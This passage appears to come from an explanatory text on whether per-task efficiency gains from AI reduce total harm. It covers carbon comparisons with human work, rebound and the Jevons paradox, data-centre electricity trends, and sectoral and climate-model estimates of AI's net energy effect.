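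The best argument for the per-task comparison on carbon is that AI's emissions per task are very small. A short chat answer now causes about 0.13 grams of emissions. Even if no human emissions stop, a thousand answers add 130 grams, less than a tenth of what an average American emits in an hour. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot for a page can reasonably ignore its carbon footprint, but the saving of 1,400 grams isn't real.

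If each AI page replaces a human page, about 0.16% of the emissions assigned to the American writer have to stop for ChatGPT to break even. If only one AI page in ten replaces a human page, the share is 1.6%. For Llama-3-70B compared with an Indian writer, whose footprint is much smaller, the shares in the same two cases are about 8% and 77%.

How much human emissions fall depends on how much work AI takes over. Handing over a single page saves a laptop's electricity at most. If a company replaces all its writers and gives up their office floor, it also avoids emissions from heating, lighting and commuting, which might add up to several percent of what those people emit. Even then, emissions fall only if no other company moves in with its own commuters.

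The laptop's emissions may not stop either, because a writer who saves 50 minutes will often spend them on another page at the same desk. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that freed time may bring "new unexpected environmental costs". They assumed that people emit as much while writing as they do on average, but that average includes driving and flying, and sitting at a desk is probably one of the lower-carbon ways to spend a waking hour. The avoidable share is positive if the writer naps in the time she saves, but it can be negative if she drives to the coast, since she will then emit more than she would have by writing.

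Tomlinson and colleagues list further effects that their figures leave out. Successful AI may lead companies to build more expensive models and users to send more prompts. Writing may also train people for other productive work, and that training would be lost if AI did the writing. Ren and colleagues call a straightforward replacement of human labour "improbable", because of rebound effects and companies' pursuit of profit. They expect a new mixture of human and AI work. Many of the human emissions in the comparison would then continue.

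### The opposite result for programming

A 2025 comparison of manual and AI-assisted programming found that the AI-assisted work emitted about 33 times as much carbon. For the manual work, the researchers used data on how much effort people put into problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website. They then ran the same problems through a process in which a language model assists a programmer, and compared the results for correctness and estimated end-to-end energy use.

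Given the ratio, the manual figure must include little more than the electricity for a computer. If it included all the emissions from the programmer's life, at 1.7 kilograms an hour, a problem that takes an hour by hand would produce 1.7 kilograms, and the AI-assisted version would have to produce 56. On the average US grid, 56 kilograms corresponds to about 146 kilowatt-hours for one contest problem, more than half of Vartziotis and colleagues' higher estimate for ten weeks of an engineer's AI use.

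That boundary explains a good part of the disagreement. Counting only the laptop's emissions instead of the writer's whole footprint cuts Tomlinson and colleagues' human figure by a factor of about 50. But the two results differ by a factor of around 21,000, since the AI emits some 640 times less than the human in one and about 33 times more in the other. Allowing for the human boundary leaves a factor of about 400, or a little over 100 when starting from Ren and colleagues' ratio of 177 for the whole footprint.

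The choice of which human emissions to count can't reverse the result by itself, since ChatGPT still emits about 12 times less per page than the laptop. The rest of the difference must come from how much computing the AI does and how many of its emissions the researchers count, compared with the time a person needs. For a one-hour problem, 33 times a laptop's electricity is about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, more than Bahi's figure for a developer's entire day with coding agents. For a four-minute problem, it is about 165 watt-hours, close to the figure for one agent task in the table. The human compares better on small problems, which take only a few minutes of laptop time, while an agent may read a lot of material before it writes a line. Counting a large share of training emissions would raise the ratio further.

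Failures also complicate the comparison, because about half of the Codeforces problems were not fully solved. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing an agent's energy by the number of goals it achieves instead of the number it finishes, whether or not it succeeds. One model in its tests, Mistral Small 24B, finished every goal but succeeded on only 76%, so its energy per finished goal was about a quarter lower than its energy per success. With a success rate of one half, the energy per solved problem is twice the energy per attempt. Newer models fail less often at such problems, so this part of the result is probably out of date.

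The comparison has one clear advantage over the two writing papers: it compares the whole assisted process, including the programmer's time at the computer, with the manual one. The AI therefore has to save enough of that time to offset its own electricity use. According to the table above, an agent task has to save about two hours of laptop use. This test is demanding, and it is realistic for carbon because the emissions from the programmer's daily life continue in both cases.

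Vartziotis and colleagues' engineer can serve as a modern example. Over ten 40-hour weeks, a 75-watt laptop uses 30 kilowatt-hours. The AI used about 10 or about 250, depending on the estimate, which is a third of the laptop's electricity or eight times as much. The engineer would have needed the laptop anyway. The AI's carbon emissions were between 4 and 96 kilograms. By Tomlinson and colleagues' method, an American's footprint over the same 400 working hours would be about 680 kilograms, so counting that whole footprint, the AI emitted much less on either estimate. But if none of the 680 kilograms stopped when the AI did the work, the AI's emissions were extra.

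### When analysts redo the sums

*From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of studies of AI's environmental impact, finds that they use "life cycle" to mean different things. Some cover only training and running a model, while others also include data collection, buildings and hardware manufacturing. Most of the carbon figures are based on coarse proxies, so they are difficult to compare or add up.

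Cook and colleagues also varied the key parameters of the case study they had reworked and found that the final estimate depended heavily on the method. They concluded that current frameworks don't capture AI's indirect effects accurately enough to guide decisions about its environmental impact.

A company could use its own records to replace some of the assumptions about the avoidable share of human emissions. It knows whether it gave up office space after adopting AI, how many people still commute, and whether it bought fewer computers. It could also ask staff to log what they did with the hours they saved. It wouldn't need to estimate a worker's entire carbon footprint, because most of those emissions would be the same whether or not AI did the work.

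## Rebound and the Jevons paradox

When AI does a task that nobody would have paid a person to do, it is often because the task has become cheap. Economists studied how people respond to cheaper work long before AI existed, mostly by asking whether machines that use less fuel per job reduce the total fuel people burn.

### Steam engines and coal

In the 1860s people in Britain often argued that better engines and furnaces would make up for a failing supply of coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it. He thought that more economical use increased consumption.

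Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Engineers measured an engine by how many pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. Engines of the 1760s averaged about 5.6 million pounds, and by the middle of the nineteenth century the best could raise 80 million. Over the same period, steam engines came to drain mines and towns, supply water and drive factory machinery. Jevons remarked that Thomas Savery's very early engine consumed no coal, because it wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run.

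He also described Scottish ironmaking, where the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. According to Jevons, a furnace that burns less coal per ton makes more profit, which attracts new investment. More iron comes to market, its price falls and people buy more of it. Eventually there are enough furnaces to burn more coal in total than before. Jevons expected future engines to have the same effect, because cheaper power would make steam ploughs and steamships worth building.

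Jevons did not think that increased use would offset every saving of coal. He made an exception for coal that people burned at home, about a third of the total. He thought that if households used less, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

### Measuring rebound

The *rebound effect* is the part of an expected saving that is lost because people respond to the improvement:

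rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is the energy that would be saved if nobody changed their behaviour. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient one should use 90. If its owner runs it more and it uses 91, the rebound is 10% of the expected saving. If it uses more than 100, the rebound is above 100%, which is the *Jevons paradox*, also called backfire.

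The same calculation applies to the office that needs 100 pages a month, where each page does 10 units of harm if a person writes it and 1 if an AI does. Switching to AI should save 900 units. If the office then orders 300 pages because they are cheap, it saves 700, a rebound of 22%. At 1,000 pages, the rebound is 100%. The 1,000 AI pages have displaced 100 human ones, so the displacement ratio is 0.1, which is break-even. If all the human's harm is avoidable, a rebound above 100% is equivalent to a displacement ratio below break-even.

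Rebound can happen in several ways:

- *Direct rebound* is extra use of the thing that became more efficient. A driver buys a car that needs less petrol and drives further.
- *Indirect rebound* comes from spending the savings on something else. The driver doesn't drive any further, but puts the petrol money towards a flight.
- *Economy-wide rebound* adds up all the effects, including changes in prices and growth. If American cars need less petrol, for example, the world price of oil falls a little and people in other countries burn more.
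- *Time rebound* comes from saved time instead of saved money. A faster road halves a commuter's journey, so she moves twice as far from the city and burns more fuel in the same half hour.

Authors draw these boundaries differently. Some count price changes as indirect rebound, which is one reason their estimates can be hard to compare. Time rebound matters a great deal for AI because AI mainly saves time. The writer who drives to the coast in her free hour is an example of time rebound.

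### When rebound passes 100%

*Demand elasticity* is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises that quantity by about 0.5%.

Suppose an engine becomes twice as efficient, and that fuel is the only cost of running it. Each unit of work now costs half as much. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, people buy 2^ε times as much work. Each unit of work needs half the fuel, so total fuel use changes by this factor:

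2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

The table gives the results for several elasticities. The expected saving is 50% in each case.

| Demand elasticity | Work done | Fuel used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | down 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | up 19% | down 41% | 19% |
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% | 41% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% | 183% |

Total use therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1. For a very small improvement, the direct rebound equals the elasticity, so economists often use one to estimate the other. For a doubling of efficiency, the two can differ, as the table shows.

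This rule assumes that the price and the harm fall by the same factor, as they do when both come from fuel. AI usually reduces the price of work by much more than the harm. At Ren and colleagues' prices, an AI page costs about 150 times less than a human one, but if the only emissions avoided are those from the writer's laptop, the AI's emissions are only about 3.6 times lower. The break-even elasticity is the logarithm of 3.6 divided by the logarithm of 150, or about 0.26, so total emissions could rise even if demand is quite inelastic. With ten minutes of human checking at the same wage, the AI page would be only about nine times cheaper, and the break-even elasticity would rise to about 0.44 after including the laptop's electricity during the checking. These calculations make the doubtful assumption that elasticity stays constant over an enormous fall in price, but they show that the usual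 threshold of 1 can be too reassuring for AI.

### Small costs and satisfied demand

Rebound is much smaller when the resource accounts for only a small part of the price. If electricity is 10% of the cost of a service and the equipment becomes twice as efficient, the price falls by 5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 8% more of the service, and electricity use falls by 46%, whereas it would rise by 41% if electricity were the whole cost. At the 10% share, electricity use would rise only if the elasticity were above 13.5.

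*The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, gives electronic appliances as an example, because people rarely think about the cost of electricity when they decide whether to use them.

Rebound may also occur in offices that use AI to check work. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what would happen if machine evaluation became much cheaper. A firm that checks 10% of its transactions could check all of them, and it could judge a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. But somebody would still have to gather evidence, choose the criteria and deal with the cases that the software flags. If most of the cost lies in that work, a cheaper model would hardly change the cost of a usable check. Hill presents this as a hypothesis to test and has no data on how firms respond.

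Demand can also reach a limit. A family in a cold house may use better insulation to heat more rooms, but once every room is warm they have little reason to use more heat. Sorrell therefore expects direct rebound for heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries to decline over time. In poorer countries, where many people still lack these services, he thinks rebound is probably larger and may sometimes exceed 100%, though there are very few studies.

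Computing once seemed to follow this pattern. According to Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, the amount of computation in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. They credit better hardware and software, and the fact that each new wave of use, such as video streaming, slowed once people had what they wanted. They argue that reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering, have no such limit because more computing keeps improving the answers. That is true of some hard problems, but it does not follow that people will pay for unlimited reasoning on every question. Somebody who wants to know when a shop closes gains nothing from an extra hour of it. ("AI's total energy use when each task needs less" looks at what has happened since.)

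### Estimates of rebound

The best evidence is on direct rebound among households in rich countries. Sorrell's review of more than 500 studies and reports put it below 30% for heating, cooling and car travel, and perhaps closer to 10% for transport. Gillingham and colleagues reviewed more recent work with stricter methods and found elasticities for petrol, driving and electricity of 0.05 to 0.40, mostly at the lower end, implying direct rebound of 5% to 40%. Including the effects of households spending the savings on other things, they put the usual figure at 20% to 40%.

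Most of these studies observe how people respond to changes in fuel prices and assume they would respond to better efficiency in the same way. That may be wrong, since drivers see the price of petrol every time they fill up, and studies comparing the two responses disagree about which is larger.

Programmes that give people new equipment produce mixed results. In one field trial, households given more efficient washing machines did barely any more washing, with an elasticity of 0.06. In Mexico, a programme that helped people replace old appliances reduced electricity use by only 7% for refrigerators, and electricity use rose after people replaced their air conditioners. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new appliances may have been better in other ways, such as being bigger or quieter, and the subsidy also left people with more money.

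AI likewise changes much more than the cost of a task. It is available at any hour and can write in languages its users don't speak, so people may use it far more than a study of prices alone would predict.

Estimates for whole economies are higher and much less certain. Sorrell found few of them in 2007, but several were above 50%. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 newer ones. The 21 that used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices, production and trade adjust across an economy, had an average rebound of 58%. The other 12 used various methods and averaged 71%. With a 58% rebound, doubling efficiency reduces energy use by 21% instead of 50%.

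Estimates vary widely around these averages. Changing the assumptions of the equilibrium models produced rebounds from about 12% to more than 200%. One of the other 12 studies reported an average of 150% across 40 countries and regions, but its figures for individual countries ran from −2,716% to 636%, which Brockway and colleagues call implausible. In earlier work, they had estimated rebound by two methods. One gave 208% for China and 13% for the United States, and the other gave 77% and 40%.

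A rebound in energy use can also differ from a rebound in harm. In one model in the review, better efficiency in Swedish homes had an energy rebound of about 40%, but carbon emissions rose. Swedish electricity is so clean that households saved very little carbon by using less of it, and spending elsewhere in the economy caused more emissions than that. An analysis of AI also has to measure benefits and harms separately, since they may grow at different rates.

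### How common the paradox is

Some energy economists have argued that the paradox is the normal outcome. According to the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate, named after Daniel Khazzoom and Len Brookes, if energy prices stay fixed, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would otherwise have been. Opponents reply that energy is a small part of most costs and that there is a limit to how much heat and travel people want.

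Gillingham and colleagues side with the opponents. They show that falling fuel prices alone cannot cause a rebound above 100%, because the price rises again as people buy more fuel. A paradox would have to come from economic growth, with efficient machines making whole industries expand. They doubt this effect is large, because firms usually use energy alongside labour and equipment rather than in place of them, so making energy more productive would give firms little reason to use much more of it. Their best guess, which they describe as subjective, is that total rebound rarely exceeds 60%: about 30% from households, 25% from fuel prices and 5% from growth.

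The 5% is the weakest part of that estimate, since they also say that growth is the effect economists know least about. The figure could be much higher if energy can easily replace other inputs, or if efficiency leads to unplanned inventions. Brockway and colleagues consider a study by Bruns and others especially significant because it relies on few prior assumptions. It estimates a rebound of about 100% for the United States after four years, but most of the other estimates in their review are below 100%.

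Sorrell's position is more useful for judging new technologies, because he asks which kinds of efficiency are likely to backfire. He considers the paradox more plausible for technologies with many uses, such as steam engines and electric motors, especially when businesses adopt them early in their development. These technologies make labour and equipment more productive as well as saving energy. Insulation has one use and adds little to growth, so it probably reduces energy use.

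By these criteria AI is more like the steam engine. It has many uses, businesses are adopting it at an early stage, and its greatest saving is in labour. Large rebounds are therefore easier to believe for AI than for refrigerators, although this comparison cannot say whether they exceed 100%. ("Jobs: when cheaper work means more workers" applies the same reasoning to employment.)

### Whether rebound is a bad thing

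Economists often object that rebound is the wrong thing to worry about, because people use more of a cheaper service only if it makes them better off. If a pensioner could afford to heat one room and insulation lets her heat three, she saves less gas than an engineer predicted, but she is warmer. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound is usually a benefit of efficiency, and that policies designed to suppress it are likely to make people worse off. Rebound would be harmful overall only if the extra use hurt other people more than it helped the users.

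That is a strong argument for letting people use a better tool more. A small charity that could never afford a translator can now publish its advice in forty languages, and the benefit may easily justify the emissions. But the argument does not support the claim that AI reduces total harm. Anyone who defends the extra translations this way accepts that total harm might rise and argues that the benefit would be worth it.

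The economists also assume that the people who choose the extra use benefit from it and that it does not harm others too much. But carbon emissions harm people who had no say in the purchase. Sorrell recommends a carbon price that rises as efficiency improves, so that energy services do not become much cheaper and the saving is not lost. This is compatible with Gillingham and colleagues' argument, because a tax equal to the damage would still allow any extra use worth more than the damage it did.

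Some harms from AI are harder to value. An employee who sends out ten reports instead of two may benefit from each one, while colleagues lose an afternoon reading them. The employee's decision shows that sending the reports was worthwhile for the employee, but not whether reading them was worth the colleagues' time.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

People often cite the Jevons paradox when a technology's use grows after it becomes more efficient. This growth alone doesn't demonstrate the paradox, because use might have grown without the improvement. Rebound, like the displacement ratio, depends on what would have happened otherwise.

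*A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (Magee and Devezas, 2016) provides a formula that separates the causes of growth in material use. Technical progress reduces the material needed for each unit of use. Rebound offsets part of that saving, equal to the progress multiplied by the demand elasticity. Growth in incomes and population increases use whether or not the technology improves.

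Suppose progress reduces the material needed by 3% a year, and the elasticity is 0.5. Rebound adds back 1.5 points. If incomes grow by 2% a year, the same elasticity adds 1 point, and population growth of 1% adds another. Total use therefore rises by 0.5% a year and is 28% higher after fifty years. Without the technical progress, it would have grown by 2% a year, to about 2.7 times its original level. The 28% rise looks like the Jevons paradox, but rebound offset only half of the technology's savings.

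Magee and Devezas examined 57 materials and products and found none in which technical progress was fast enough to reduce total use. This is good evidence that technical progress alone rarely cuts material use. But their test includes income and population growth, so it does not show that rebound exceeded 100% in all 57 cases.

Jevons's own examples have the same weakness. Britain's population, trade and income were growing throughout the period he described, so people would have wanted more iron even if the furnaces had not improved. The writer he quotes attributed the iron trade's growth only "in some part" to the more efficient furnaces. Jevons explains convincingly how cheap coal power created new uses, and a steam engine as wasteful as Savery's could never have spread so far, but his figures don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency.

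The data-centre figures show how uncertain rebound estimates can be. Between 2010 and 2018 the electricity needed for each unit of computation fell by about 84%. If computing would not have grown without that improvement, the rebound was about 107%, just above the 100% needed for the paradox. If computing would have grown just as much anyway, the rebound was zero. The true figure must be somewhere in between, since companies would hardly have paid for six and a half times as much computing on 2010 equipment, but it cannot be worked out from the totals alone.

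Sorrell adds that growing use can also lead to better efficiency. A company that expects to answer billions of questions has good reason to spend money on making each answer cheaper. Its efficiency and electricity use would then rise together even if the lower price attracted no extra questions.

Luccioni and colleagues consider it highly plausible that more efficient AI models will increase total resource use. But they note that during the dot-com boom around 2000, people predicted an explosion in computing's electricity use that never came, partly because they underestimated efficiency improvements.

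## AI's total energy use when each task needs less

Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less energy than a year earlier, which implies about 8 watt-hours in 2024. If the number and kind of prompts had stayed the same, Google would have needed 97% less electricity to answer them.

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). This estimate comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose global estimates are the most widely used. Electricity use at sites designed for AI rose by 50%, even though the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

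The IEA's central projection is that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's total. That projection has hardly changed since 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that in November the agency still thought demand could double by 2030.

### What drives the total up

The IEA reports that the main AI model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. With three times as many users, AI's electricity use would have fallen by 70% if energy per task fell tenfold and each user did the same things as before. It instead rose by 50% at the AI sites, so computing work per user must have grown about fivefold. This figure is rough because those sites also train models and do work that no user asked for.

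Short text answers can't account for much of that work. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, the electricity that data centres used in 2025 would have been enough to answer about 670 prompts a day for every person on Earth. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data centres' total use. In an IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) concluded that the projected growth depends on newer uses such as agents.

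These uses need far more energy. Bahi's central figure for one coding-agent task is 150 watt-hours, equal to the energy of 625 median Gemini prompts. It is also about 19 times the energy one Gemini prompt used before the 33-fold improvement.

An AI agent does far more than answer a question, so comparing its energy use with that of a single prompt compares different amounts of work. But total energy use depends on what people ask for, and many who used to ask for a paragraph of advice now ask for a finished program.

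The median does not show this change. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are short prompts that use 0.24 watt-hours each, and the other five are agent tasks that use 150 each. The median request still uses 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is 7.7, close to Google's median before the improvement. The five agent tasks use 97% of the electricity. Google's figure covers only text prompts in its apps, so it would not reflect a shift to agent tasks.

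Agents also remove a limit on demand, which is the time people have to read or skim a chatbot's answers. An agent can work through the night on a task that takes its user a minute to describe. People will still stop paying for agents when the results aren't worth the price, but demand could grow a lot before then.

Training also adds to total energy use, and developers who make it more efficient often use the saved energy for more computing. AI developers rely on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computation. Luccioni and colleagues argue that these laws encourage developers to build ever larger models. A developer who finds a way to train last year's model with a tenth of the energy could choose to use less, but a competitor who uses as much energy as before will have a better model to sell.

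For the next year or so, the supply of chips may matter more than any of this. The IEA expects a shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and developers also face long waits for grid connections and turbines. If companies run every AI chip they can get, a more efficient model lets the same number of chips serve more requests. The rebound is then close to 100%, and total electricity use depends on how many chips the factories can make.

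### Whether efficiency will catch up

In 2022 David Patterson, a computer scientist at Google, and his colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training AI models would level off and then shrink as models, chips and data centres improved. Luccioni and colleagues call this a textbook example of ignoring indirect effects. They note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips were becoming more efficient. Data centres' total electricity use also rose, even as they wasted less on cooling and other overheads.

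They also argue that AI can raise energy use outside computing. New AI features can lead people to replace phones that still work. Apple, for example, released its AI software only for its most recent iPhones. AI also helps companies sell things, and Amazon's recommendation system produces almost a third of its annual sales. Better targeting may use little electricity in the data centre but still lead to more factories, lorries and packaging. Measures of energy per prompt leave out these effects.

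Some of AI's indirect effects can reduce emissions. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study based on Google Maps data which found that AI-assisted navigation reduced emissions by an average of 3.4%. They also note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google made almost 30% of all corporate long-term purchases of renewable power in 2020, which helped developers finance new wind and solar farms.

Chip sales would probably have grown even without better efficiency, because companies wanted many more chips after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. A stronger reason for doubt is that the dot-com predictions about computing's electricity use were wrong. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who study the energy use of computing, examined those predictions in 2021 and, according to Luccioni and colleagues, blamed poor data, flawed methods and inaccurate reporting. Luccioni and colleagues accept this history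 and, like Koomey and Masanet, ask technology companies to publish more detailed figures, but they argue that AI need not follow the same path as earlier technologies.

The figures since then support that reply. Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, nearly three times the percentage rise over the whole of 2010 to 2018. Part of the earlier saving came from moving computing out of small, wasteful server rooms into large, well-run sites, which a company can do only once. The best sites now use just 10% to 20% more electricity than their computers need, so they have little overhead left to cut.

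Koomey and Masanet's warning still applies to forecasts. In January 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests to connect more than 230 gigawatts of new large users, mostly data centres, while its record demand was 85 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built. The IEA kept its 2030 projection roughly the same even though large technology companies expected to invest 75% more in 2026 than in the year before, partly because nobody can build or power data centres that quickly.

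### Energy use outside the data centre

AI can also change how much energy people use in offices, factories and transport. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy final users consume worldwide, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But it also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4%, which could cancel the savings.

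He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimate the balance for the United States. They calculate the change in each sector's energy use as:

ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

- E is the energy used in the work that AI could affect.
- α is the extent of adoption, from 0 to 1.
- η is the share of energy that AI saves per unit of activity.
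- ε is the growth in activity that follows, such as extra goods made or miles driven. (In the section on rebound, ε stood for demand elasticity.)
- E_new is the energy used by activities that didn't exist before AI.

Suppose a sector uses 100 units of energy, adopts AI fully and starts no new kinds of activity. If AI saves 20% of the energy per unit of activity, the sector needs 80 units for its old output. It needs 88 if activity then grows by 10%, and 112 if activity grows by 40%. Energy use returns to 100 units when activity grows by 25%, because 80 × 1.25 = 100. In general, if AI saves a fraction η of the energy per unit of activity, the break-even growth is η/(1 − η). This is always larger than η because the growth applies to a smaller amount of energy.

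To estimate E, He and colleagues used an earlier study's scores for the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up. They assigned each occupation to commercial buildings, industry, or freight and commercial transport, then averaged the scores in each sector, weighted by employment. The average for commercial buildings was 62%, so they counted 62% of those buildings' energy as exposed to AI. Exposed energy across the three sectors came to 12.1 of 35.9 quads. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 293 terawatt-hours.

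They then separated tasks that AI could do alone from those where it would assist a worker, and gave each kind a range of possible energy savings and a range of possible growth in activity. They assumed that cheaper work would increase activity four times as strongly in industry and transport as in commercial buildings, because people want only so much heating and office space. They ran 10,000 simulations with values drawn from these ranges. The percentages in the table are calculated from the average of each range. The net change is the median of the simulations, shown with the range that contains 90% of them.

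| Sector | Exposed energy (quads) | Energy saved per unit of activity | Growth in activity | Break-even growth | Net change (quads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 4.2 | 15% | 12% | 18% | −0.22 (−0.50 to +0.08) |
| Industry | 4.5 | 17% | 55% | 21% | +1.25 (+0.49 to +2.19) |
| Freight and commercial transport | 3.4 | 21% | 69% | 26% | +1.12 (+0.40 to +2.02) |
| All three | 12.1 | | | | +2.16 (+0.52 to +4.12) |

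He and colleagues compare the 2.16 quads with about 0.6 quads for US data centres, and conclude that energy planners are focusing on the smaller part of AI's footprint. But the first figure assumes full adoption at an unstated date, while the second is for 2023. They also cite a forecast that US data centres will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, which is 1.1 to 2.0 quads, so the two could be about equal by the time AI is fully adopted. The data centre figures also count only the electricity used, and a gas power station burns roughly two units of gas for every unit of electricity it delivers.

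The growth rates are the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody has measured how much AI increases activity in these sectors, so He and colleagues borrowed values from studies of other technologies, including a 55% rebound in US manufacturing and the increase in driving after ride-hailing apps arrived. They say the ranges cover possible scenarios and don't predict AI's effect.

Some of the borrowed values also measure the share of the expected saving that is lost, as most rebound studies do, while ε is the growth in activity. If AI saves 17% of the energy per unit and 55% of that saving is lost, activity has grown by only about 11%, and total energy use has fallen. When He and colleagues converted the borrowed values, the total increase halved to about 1.1 quads, though industry and transport still used more energy and commercial buildings still used less.

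The growth rates in the table amount to a rebound of about 66% of the energy saved in commercial buildings and more than 260% in industry and transport. The economy-wide estimates that Brockway and colleagues reviewed averaged 58% to 71%. A rebound of 260% is still possible for AI, because it saves labour as well as energy. A lorry without a driver may burn only a little less fuel per mile but cost much less to run, so companies could send far more freight by road. These labour savings are a reason to expect a large rebound, but planners can't tell from them whether the figure is 90% or 260%.

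In simulations by He and colleagues, industry and transport used more energy in over 99% of runs. That result depends on how strongly each sector's activity responds to lower costs, and the ranges they chose for that response lie entirely on one side of the break-even point or the other. They warn that the percentage describes their assumptions and isn't a probability. Commercial buildings saved energy in 88% of the simulations, but that result is also fragile because the heating stays on when an office worker finishes early.

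These estimates assume full adoption. He and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude at work to estimate how much energy use is already exposed to AI. They found only about 1.4 quads, mostly in commercial buildings. If each sector's exposed energy changes by the same proportion as in their main result, the net effect of today's use is close to zero, because a small saving in offices cancels small increases elsewhere. The large increase they project would come later, if AI spreads through factories and freight.

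The main result also leaves out E_new, because He and colleagues expect wholly new industries to take decades to develop. Including them would raise the estimate, though AI could also replace some existing products with ones that use less energy.

### Adding AI to a climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang, in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, consider those longer-term effects. They added an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model that links economic growth, emissions, warming and the economic damage from warming. In their version, AI data centres emit carbon, AI applications help the rest of the economy to emit less, and the growth AI brings increases emissions everywhere.

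The model covers two possible scenarios for AI. In one, AI resembles earlier computers and the internet, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year over the second half of this century, compared with 1.8% by 2100 without AI. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% a year. The table shows the model's results for 2100 if climate policy stays weak.

| | No AI | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
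|---|---|---|---|
| Income growth per person | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Total emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by economic growth | | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Extra warming | | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

Subtracting the totals shows that AI's useful applications cut emissions by about 8 billion tonnes in the first case and 12 billion in the second, less than economic growth adds in each case. Total emissions would therefore rise even if every data centre ran on clean power, unless the applications were much more effective than the model assumes. Ye, Tol and Wang calculate that, to offset AI's emissions, the applications would have to cut the whole economy's emissions per unit of output by around 28% in the first case and 90% in the second.

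The most important assumption here is economic growth. The difference between 0.1°C and 0.8°C comes almost entirely from which historical technology AI is assumed to resemble, and the evidence for the faster case consists of growth rates in past industrial revolutions. An AI boom in software and finance might need far less energy per dollar than one in steel and railways. The IEA gives this reason for expecting AI to have a proportionally smaller effect on energy demand than on economic growth.

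These runs also assume weak climate policy, with an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year to only about $43 by 2100. An extra dollar of output adds much less carbon in an economy that has mostly stopped burning coal and gas.

The other is how much carbon each dollar of AI equipment emits. Ye, Tol and Wang based their starting figure of 220 million tonnes on estimates for all data centres around 2020. AI did only a small part of data centres' work then, so the model probably overstates the emissions from AI equipment. Emissions per dollar fall over time at a rate they set in advance, so the model can't show whether cheaper prompts lead people to use more of them. Even in the slower case, computing emits 9.9 billion tonnes a year by 2100, about 28 times what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035. That is hard to believe unless AI spending grows enormously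 and the electricity stays dirty for decades.

In the model, the costs of the extra warming under weak climate policy cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the slower case and a quarter in the faster one, so people are still better off overall. Under the model's optimal carbon tax, those costs fall to 3.6% and 1.1% of the gains. Strong climate policy also raises investment in AI, because AI companies earn better returns in a less damaged economy.

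## Error rates and the number of errors

Errors add up in the same way as energy use:

number of errors = error rate × exposure

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for error, such as miles driven, benefit claims decided or questions answered. A per-task comparison covers only the error rate.

If an AI makes 80% fewer errors per unit of work than people do, it can do five times as much work before it makes as many errors as they did. In general, if the error rate falls by a fraction s, the amount of work can grow to 1/(1 − s) times its old level without increasing the number of errors. He and colleagues use the same break-even for energy.

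| Reduction in errors per unit | Break-even exposure | Growth before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 25% |
| 35% | 1.5 times | 54% |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |
| 68% | 3.1 times | 213% |
| 80% | 5 times | 400% |
| 95% | 20 times | 1,900% |

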